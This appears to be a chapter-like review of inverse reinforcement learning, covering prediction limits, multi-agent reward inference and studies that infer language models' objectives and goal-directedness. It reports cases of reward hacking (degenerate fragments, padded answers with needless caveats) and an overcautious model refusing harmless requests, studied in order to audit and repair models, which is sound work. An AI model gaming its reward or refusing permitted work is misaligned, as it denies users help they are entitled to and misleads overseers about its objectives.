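An observer can use a reward and a new environment's dynamics to predict an agent's behaviour there only if the agent knows those dynamics too. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what happens when the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs about the new environment. They otherwise make the task easy by assuming that the observer knows the agent's aim, and that the agent always does what it thinks best and correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. They call such an agent "grounded" in that environment.

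Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Each patient belongs to one of five equally common groups, but neither the AI nor the observer can directly see which one.

| Group | Blood pressure | Recovers on treatment 0 | Recovers on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | No | Yes |
| 2 | Poor | No | Yes |
| 3 | Poor | Yes | No |
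| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1 if it has to treat everyone alike. Now suppose its patients also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. In the earlier data, 40 per cent of patients had good blood pressure without this drug. All such patients recover on treatment 1, and half recover on treatment 0. But nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond once their blood pressure is good.

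The data are now consistent with treatment 1 curing anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 from 20 to 80 per cent. At worst for treatment 1, it cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80, so its advantage is −0.4. At worst for treatment 0, it cures 20 per cent and treatment 1 cures everyone, so its advantage is −0.8. An AI that believed the first case would choose treatment 0, and one that believed the second would choose treatment 1. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

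Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't give tighter bounds than these when a change fixes some variable at a known value. In this example, the observer could predict the choice only if one treatment's advantage among patients who already had good blood pressure, as a share of all patients, exceeded the share who didn't. The advantage is 20 per cent of all patients and 60 per cent didn't have good blood pressure, so the observer can't predict the choice. The observer can narrow the bounds by watching the AI in more environments or by learning how the causes of recovery are related. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed without knowing what, behaviour gives no information about the choice.

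The bounds also widen when the observer is less sure about the AI itself:

| What the observer knows about the AI | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its aim is recovery and its beliefs match the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its aim is recovery and its beliefs approximately match the data | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy by its own standard | −0.64 | −0.82 |
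| Its own standard of health may be unrelated to recovery | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI has learned its own idea of health, which usually agrees with the recorded outcome but isn't the same thing. An observer using IRL generally has to infer the aim as well, so these limits add to the ambiguity about the reward. But they are worst-case limits, and an observer who judges some beliefs more plausible than others can make a useful guess where the limits allow no certain prediction.

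Some questions about the AI's intentions cannot be answered from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well under the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair, and also with it believing they are quite unfair.

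### Other agents as hidden circumstances

The results of an action may also depend on what other agents are doing. Suppose the commuter and a colleague each lose 1 point if they take the same road, and otherwise have no preference between the roads. They talk by phone before leaving, and each adjusts to the other's plan. If both choose softly, with σ = 1, they end up on different roads 73 per cent of the time. But the commuter takes each road half the time, so a neighbour who records only her choices will conclude that she doesn't care which road she takes, when in fact she wants to avoid her colleague.

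*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extends AIRL to such situations. Each agent has its own reward function, which may depend on everyone's actions, and its own discriminator, which is split into a reward term and a shaping term, as in AIRL. A reward model that takes both drivers' choices as input can recover the commuter's wish to avoid her colleague, because it can compare how often they take the same road with how often they would by chance.

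The behavioural model now has to specify how the agents respond to each other. Yu and colleagues assume what they call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. The agents take turns to revise their actions, and each chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its own long-run value from that action, given what the others currently plan to do. The equilibrium is the pattern of joint actions that results after many rounds. For tasks with several steps, the definition starts with the last step and works backwards. Yu and colleagues chose this equilibrium over the Nash equilibrium, in which every agent gives a best response to the others, because a Nash equilibrium doesn't allow for mistakes.

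Computing the probability of a joint action under this equilibrium is usually infeasible. The method therefore multiplies the probabilities of each agent's action given the others' actions, an approximation called a pseudolikelihood. With enough data, this gives the same reward parameters as the full calculation, provided the agents are in the assumed equilibrium and it is the only one. If the commuter's colleague ignores her plans, or if one of them is still learning how the other behaves, the observer will again mistake an error in the behavioural model for a preference.

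Yu and colleagues tested the method, MA-AIRL, against MA-GAIL (a multi-agent version of GAIL) on simulated tasks. In the competitive task, a runner tries to reach a target while an opponent tries to infer the target's location from the runner's movements and block the way. Each method received 200 demonstrations of 50 steps from agents trained on the true rewards. The table shows how closely the learned rewards for whole episodes correlated with the true ones.

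| Measure | Agent | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | Runner | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| Linear correlation | Opponent | 0.392 | 0.667 |
| Rank correlation | Runner | 0.424 | 0.534 |
| Rank correlation | Opponent | 0.653 | 0.907 |

MA-AIRL did better on every measure. In a cooperative task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high but fell sharply during training, as expected from a discriminator that ends up giving 0.5 for everything, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. But MA-AIRL's rank correlation of 0.534 for the runner is modest, given that the demonstrators were trained on a fixed reward and the observer could see everything both agents did. Yu and colleagues trained the demonstrators with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, which may not reach exactly the equilibrium their behavioural model assumes, and this mismatch may account for part of the remaining error.

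## Inferring the objectives of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They often then fine-tune it on example answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the language model's answers and the language model learns to get higher scores. Users rarely see the reward model, and the language model may have learned something other than what its developers intended. An observer can try to find out what it learned by treating its answers as demonstrations and inferring a reward from them.

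### Text as a decision process

For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action adds its token to the end of the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) uses this formulation to apply IRL to language models. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also compute the probability of every token, instead of estimating it from a tally as the commuter's neighbour must.

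Knowing the dynamics doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity. In the three rooms, swapping the doors showed whether the agent liked a door or the room behind it. In text, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, and no other step produces it. A reward for writing the token is therefore equivalent to a reward for the resulting text, so restricting the reward to states, as Fu and colleagues did, rules out almost nothing. The observer also can't create a second environment by changing the dynamics, because a new prompt only starts the same process from a different text.

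Suppose a model has three possible answers when someone asks its opinion of a film. With σ = 1 and no discounting, both rewards in this table produce exactly the probabilities shown.

| Answer | Probability | Reward for the finished answer | Reward for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quite good" | 60% | 1.10 | −0.22, then −0.29 |
| "Quite dull" | 20% | 0 | −0.22, then −1.39 |
| "No comment" | 20% | 0 | −1.61, then 0 |

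Under the first reward, the model's objective is to praise the film, and it writes "Quite" only because the praise begins with that word. Under the second, the log-policy reward, the word "Quite" itself gets 1.39 more reward than "No". An observer who only wants to predict what the model will write can use either reward. For every answer to this prompt, the two total rewards differ by the same constant, 1.61.

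Researchers can therefore avoid the ambiguity by giving each complete answer a single score. But that score is the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a constant, so it measures only how likely the model is to write that answer. To infer more than this, researchers have to compare the model with something else, such as the same model before RLHF.

The dynamics are harder to know when the model can use tools. If its action is a web search, the next state includes the results, which depend on the search engine and on what other people have published. A model whose objective is to issue searches and one whose objective is to find answers may behave alike until the search engine fails, so the choice between shaped rewards again affects predictions.

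### Adversarial imitation of text

Researchers first applied adversarial methods to language models to train them. The language model learned to imitate the writers of the reference texts, who were the observed agents. According to Wulfmeier and colleagues, this work began in 2017 with a method called SeqGAN, and others adapted GAIL to text in 2021.

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared GAIL with ordinary supervised training and with IQ-Learn, which has no discriminator. They trained T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters to summarise news articles and solve school mathematics problems. GAIL worked only if the model started with supervised training, so that its text already resembled the references, and if supervised training continued during GAIL. With PaLM 2, a newer family of models, GAIL was very hard to stabilise.

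GAIL was also slow. On the smallest T5 model, a GAIL update took 451 milliseconds, plus about the same again to generate the text for it, while a supervised update took 189 milliseconds. The IRL methods improved accuracy slightly, and IQ-Learn made the models' answers clearly more varied. In robotics, practice in the environment helps an imitator learn to recover from its mistakes. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that it helps less with text because a model can't take back a token it has already written.

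Their analysis of rewards covers only IQ-Learn, not GAIL's discriminator. Their version of IQ-Learn minimises, on average over the reference texts,

λ(v(s) + log π(a|s) − γv(s′))² − log π(a|s)

The last term is ordinary supervised training. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy π and the value function v imply under Cao and colleagues' formula, so the first term favours values that keep the rewards small. Without this term, v would be arbitrary, because the method computes v from the network's raw scores for the possible tokens, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the token probabilities unchanged.

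The researchers then checked whether answers with a higher total reward also scored better on the usual measures. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, which were scored by the words they shared with a reference summary. It was 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. For models with supervised training alone, it was between −0.05 and 0.04. The learned reward therefore carries some information about quality. But there was no true reward to compare it with, and it describes what distinguishes the reference texts, not a language model's objective.

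### Three attempts to recover a known reward

To infer a language model's own objectives, the observer has to treat the model as the demonstrator. Three studies do this with models whose training reward the researchers knew. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the demonstrations well above the alternatives. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL, and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a contrastive method. None of them trains a copy against a discriminator, so their results concern reward inference in general.

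In each case, the researchers trained a model using RLHF with a reward they had chosen, inferred a reward from the model's outputs before and after training, and compared the two rewards.

| Study | Observed models | Known objective | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | Avoiding toxic language | The inferred reward classified 84% and 89% of sentences correctly |
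| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Avoiding toxic language; in a separate test, helpfulness | On the two Llama models, it preferred the trained model's text in 75% and 77% of pairs for toxicity, and 73% for helpfulness |
| Beigi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Five different reward models | It agreed with the true reward on 84% to 88% of pairs |

These percentages measure different things. In the second row, even the true reward could score below 100 per cent, because the untrained model sometimes writes the cleaner continuation.

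### Sorted examples and sixty rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues fitted a single linear layer on top of the language model's internal representation of a sentence. They trained it on 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic, and tested it on 500 others. The loss penalised the reward more heavily when it scored a toxic sentence above a non-toxic one.

Sorting the sentences by toxicity already revealed most of the objective that the method was supposed to infer. A classifier trained on such data will learn to detect toxicity whatever the language model's objective, provided the model's representations contain the information. An observer who didn't already suspect that toxicity mattered couldn't have sorted the sentences this way. By the end of training, the inferred rewards were also slightly better at recognising toxic sentences than the reward model used in RLHF, whereas a faithful reconstruction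 should have copied that model's mistakes.

The researchers also retrained the original models with the inferred rewards. The table shows how often the retrained models' outputs were toxic on a separate set of prompts.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| RLHF with the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
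| RLHF with a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.51% | 23.60% |

The results for the smaller model are reasonable evidence that the inferred reward can replace the true one to reduce toxicity, even on new prompts. The results for the larger model provide much less evidence, because the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

Other rewards would have done about as well at classification. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards classified sentences similarly well, but some gave large positive scores to harmless sentences while others gave large negative scores to toxic ones. They consider this a strength, because the different rewards might reflect different human preferences. This is doubtful, since all 60 came from the same training run on the same sentences. Some of the variation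 may also be just an added constant, which doesn't matter here.

### Inferring a range of rewards

Bou and colleagues keep track of how uncertain the reward is. They treat a whole continuation of about 20 tokens as one action, so there is no later reward to separate from the present one. The reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(o), where o is the continuation and φ comes from the language model's internal states. For each prompt, they compare a continuation o⁺ from the model after RLHF with a continuation o⁻ from the model before it. The probability that the reward favours o⁺ is

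1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

where α is a fixed scale. The observer starts with a wide bell curve of possible values for each weight, centred on zero, and narrows the curves as the pairs come in. The result is a distribution over rewards. In this study the continuations don't have to be sorted by toxicity, because it is enough to know which model wrote each one.

The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They used the average reward after each round to train the original Llama-3.2-1B model again. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which the model got high scores without doing what people wanted. It avoided toxic words by answering some prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the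 true reward.

Agreement with the pairs would have given the observer little warning. In a separate comparison, a reward fitted in one round scored the trained model's continuation higher in 76.0 per cent of pairs, and one fitted in five rounds did so in 75.2 per cent. This is useful evidence that rewards with almost the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter once a model optimises them. The prompts for the retraining test were new but came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how the rewards would work with other kinds of request.

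Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to less ambiguity in the reward. They measure this ambiguity with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The log-determinant was −196 after the single round and −897 after five. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 dimensions, so if each one is a feature, the average variance fell by only about 29 per cent. Exact Bayesian calculations would give the same result after five rounds as after one round on all the data, so the gap must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the researchers' approximation. A narrow distribution over the weights also doesn't show that the right reward is a weighted sum of these features.

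An observer can use the remaining uncertainty to find answers for which the inferred reward may be unreliable. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the resulting texts. In random pairs of one affected and one unaffected text, the reward's uncertainty was higher for the affected text 86 to 88 per cent of the time. The average reward distinguished the two 63 to 71 per cent of the time, and an ordinary toxicity score did little better than chance.

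They also report a correlation of 0.989 between a text's uncertainty and its distance from the training texts, and conclude that the uncertainty indicates when the method's scores are unreliable. But the variance of the reward for a text is Σ_j φ_j(o)² σ_j², where σ_j² is the variance of weight j. This grows as the features move away from their average, regardless of the language model's objective. The formula therefore nearly guarantees the correlation, and a text that resembles the training data can still get a wrong score with low uncertainty.

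### Comparing a model with its earlier self

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence. Beigi and colleagues use this penalty to interpret the difference between the two models. If π₀ is the original model, π_E is the trained one and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

R(x,τ)/β = log π_E(τ|x) − log π₀(τ|x) + log Z(x)

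for a prompt x and an answer τ. The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so the observer can identify the reward up to a constant for each prompt, in units of β.

Suppose that before RLHF the film critic answered "Quite good" 20 per cent of the time, "Quite dull" 60 per cent and "No comment" 20 per cent, and that after RLHF the figures are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The differences in log-probability are 1.10, −1.10 and 0. The trained model is as likely to answer "Quite dull" as "No comment", but the differences show that training discouraged "Quite dull" and did not change the probability of "No comment".

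To estimate the reward, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the original model. The network scores each answer, and the formula for a soft-optimal policy converts the scores into probabilities of picking each answer. The constant Z(x) and the original model's probabilities cancel out, so the method doesn't need to calculate them.

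This network is much like an adversarial discriminator, but the two models it compares stay fixed. Unlike in GAIL, the difference between them therefore remains throughout, and the researchers don't have to train a policy while they learn the reward. However, the inferred reward reflects only what changed during RLHF, so it omits any aim that the original model already had and RLHF didn't affect. The formula also assumes that RLHF reached the best policy, so if answers got longer because of a quirk in the training, the method will infer a reward for length.

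In tests with five reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction incorrectly gives 0.89 as the minimum. The two rewards also agreed on about nine in ten of the highest-scoring answers, which matters because training encourages these answers most. The comparison doesn't separate familiar kinds of prompt from unfamiliar ones, so it provides little evidence about how well the inferred rewards transfer to unfamiliar prompts.

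Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model on the inferred reward to imitate the trained model, and compared the result with imitations made by other methods. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each imitation's answers beat the trained model's.

| Model | True reward | Wins against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Supervised training on the trained model's answers | 3.78 | 38.5% |
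| Contrastive IRL, then RLHF | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The inferred reward recovered about 94 per cent of the improvement. Direct preference optimisation recovered about 99 per cent without a separate reward model, by training the policy to prefer the trained model's answers. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that an inferred reward matches the model's aims. The advantage of a separate reward is that an observer can examine it.

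Beigi and colleagues examine their reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The researchers take answers they know to be reward hacks and look for features that raise the reward on those answers by at least two standard deviations more than usual. For a model that wrote excessively long answers, they found 22 such features. When GPT-4o summarised the passages that activated these features most, it described patterns such as padding, repetition and needless caveats.

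The combined score of the suspicious features was also good at identifying hacked answers. In three kinds of hacking, it ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the reward from RLHF. Removing these features from the reward and penalising them in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent in a model that had become overcautious.

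These results show that an inferred reward can help repair a model, but the paper's claim that the method finds each kind of hacking "without being told what to look for" is too strong. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of each kind, as the authors acknowledge. An observer who doesn't know that a model pads its answers has no such examples.

### Whether a language model agent pursues one goal

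In all three studies, the researchers had just trained the models to increase one known reward, so it was reasonable to look for a single objective. It is less clear that one reward can describe a language model that acts over many steps. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a small maze, and it had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

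The model chose optimal moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is some evidence that it was pursuing the goal rather than following a habit such as usually going right.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

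If the model would otherwise have chosen between the routes at random, a soft-optimal observer would conclude that the key was worth 0.72 to the model. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't fully suppress this association. If reaching the key required a detour, an agent that valued the key should give it up once the detour was long enough to outweigh that value, while an association might have the same effect however long the detour was, or disappear if the map used a different symbol.

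A wrong move can also result from a wrong belief about the maze. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly but located the model and the goal only roughly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one.

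This could mean that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were failures to locate it. But with only four possible moves, and often two good ones, even an unrelated map would make some of the wrong moves look right. The reconstructed map also fit the model's moves less well overall, since about 83 per cent of them were optimal on it, against 87 per cent in the real maze. The authors attribute this to treating an imprecise representation of location as a single square.

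Earlier results show that an observer who can design environments can identify an agent's reward if the agent always acts optimally. Arghal and colleagues think that language model agents are unlikely to meet the necessary assumptions, and they recommend examining the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

### When beliefs and actions disagree

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined such probes with IRL in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They recorded 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in one maze with a key and a door. They modelled the agent as choosing each move with probability proportional to exp(g(s′)), where s′ is the state the move leads to and g(s) is the value of state s. These values include whatever the agent expects to gain later, so they are closer to the long-run values of the earlier sections than to a reward.

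Using the model's internal activity from after it reasoned, the researchers inferred values that predicted 45.2 per cent of the agent's moves in held-out data, compared with 29.2 per cent using activity from before it reasoned and 25 per cent for guessing. The agent may still have had a consistent goal despite these low figures, because when the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and asked for a move, the move was optimal 76.7 per cent of the time. Assuming that the agent just wanted to finish the maze might well have predicted its moves better than the inferred values did.

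The study's main measure is the belief–action gap, the difference in expected value between the best action, given what the agent seems to believe, and the action it takes. Suppose the agent in the three rooms values G at 1 and W at 0, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the left door leads to G. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so if the agent goes right, the gap is 0.6. The agent loses another 0.2 because it is uncertain which door leads to G, rather than because it acts against its beliefs.

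In the maze, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, while the probes' estimates of the agent's location became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the agent's beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. This conclusion needs some caution because they fitted the values to the agent's own moves, separately for each stage, and values that predict the moves better will tend to show a smaller gap.

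Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose to move into a wall, but when the researchers asked whether a wall blocked that direction, it correctly said yes. Walking into a wall in this maze leaves the agent where it is, so an observer who infers values from moves will treat the mistake as a choice to stay and raise their estimate of the value of the agent's current square.

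The model's changes of mind don't seem to depend much on corrected beliefs either. Okcu and colleagues found 682 points in its reasoning where its preferred move changed. They asked it six questions about the current state of the maze before and after each change, and an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. The questions may have missed some relevant beliefs, such as what the model expected to happen several moves later.

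Reading a model's reasoning helps to explain its move, but can mislead readers about when the model settled on it. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning also contained an explicit decision, the preference had almost always settled before that decision, by a median of 523 tokens.

The reasoning text still strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers gave the model a maze position and part of its reasoning about a different position, it usually favoured the move that matched that reasoning. In another test, they added one sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice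 in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

The sentence didn't change the maze or the task, so a reward that depends only on the agent's position can't explain the switch. In the text formulation, the reasoning is part of the state. An observer who records only positions and moves misses that reasoning, and may mistake the sentence's effect for a preference about where to go.
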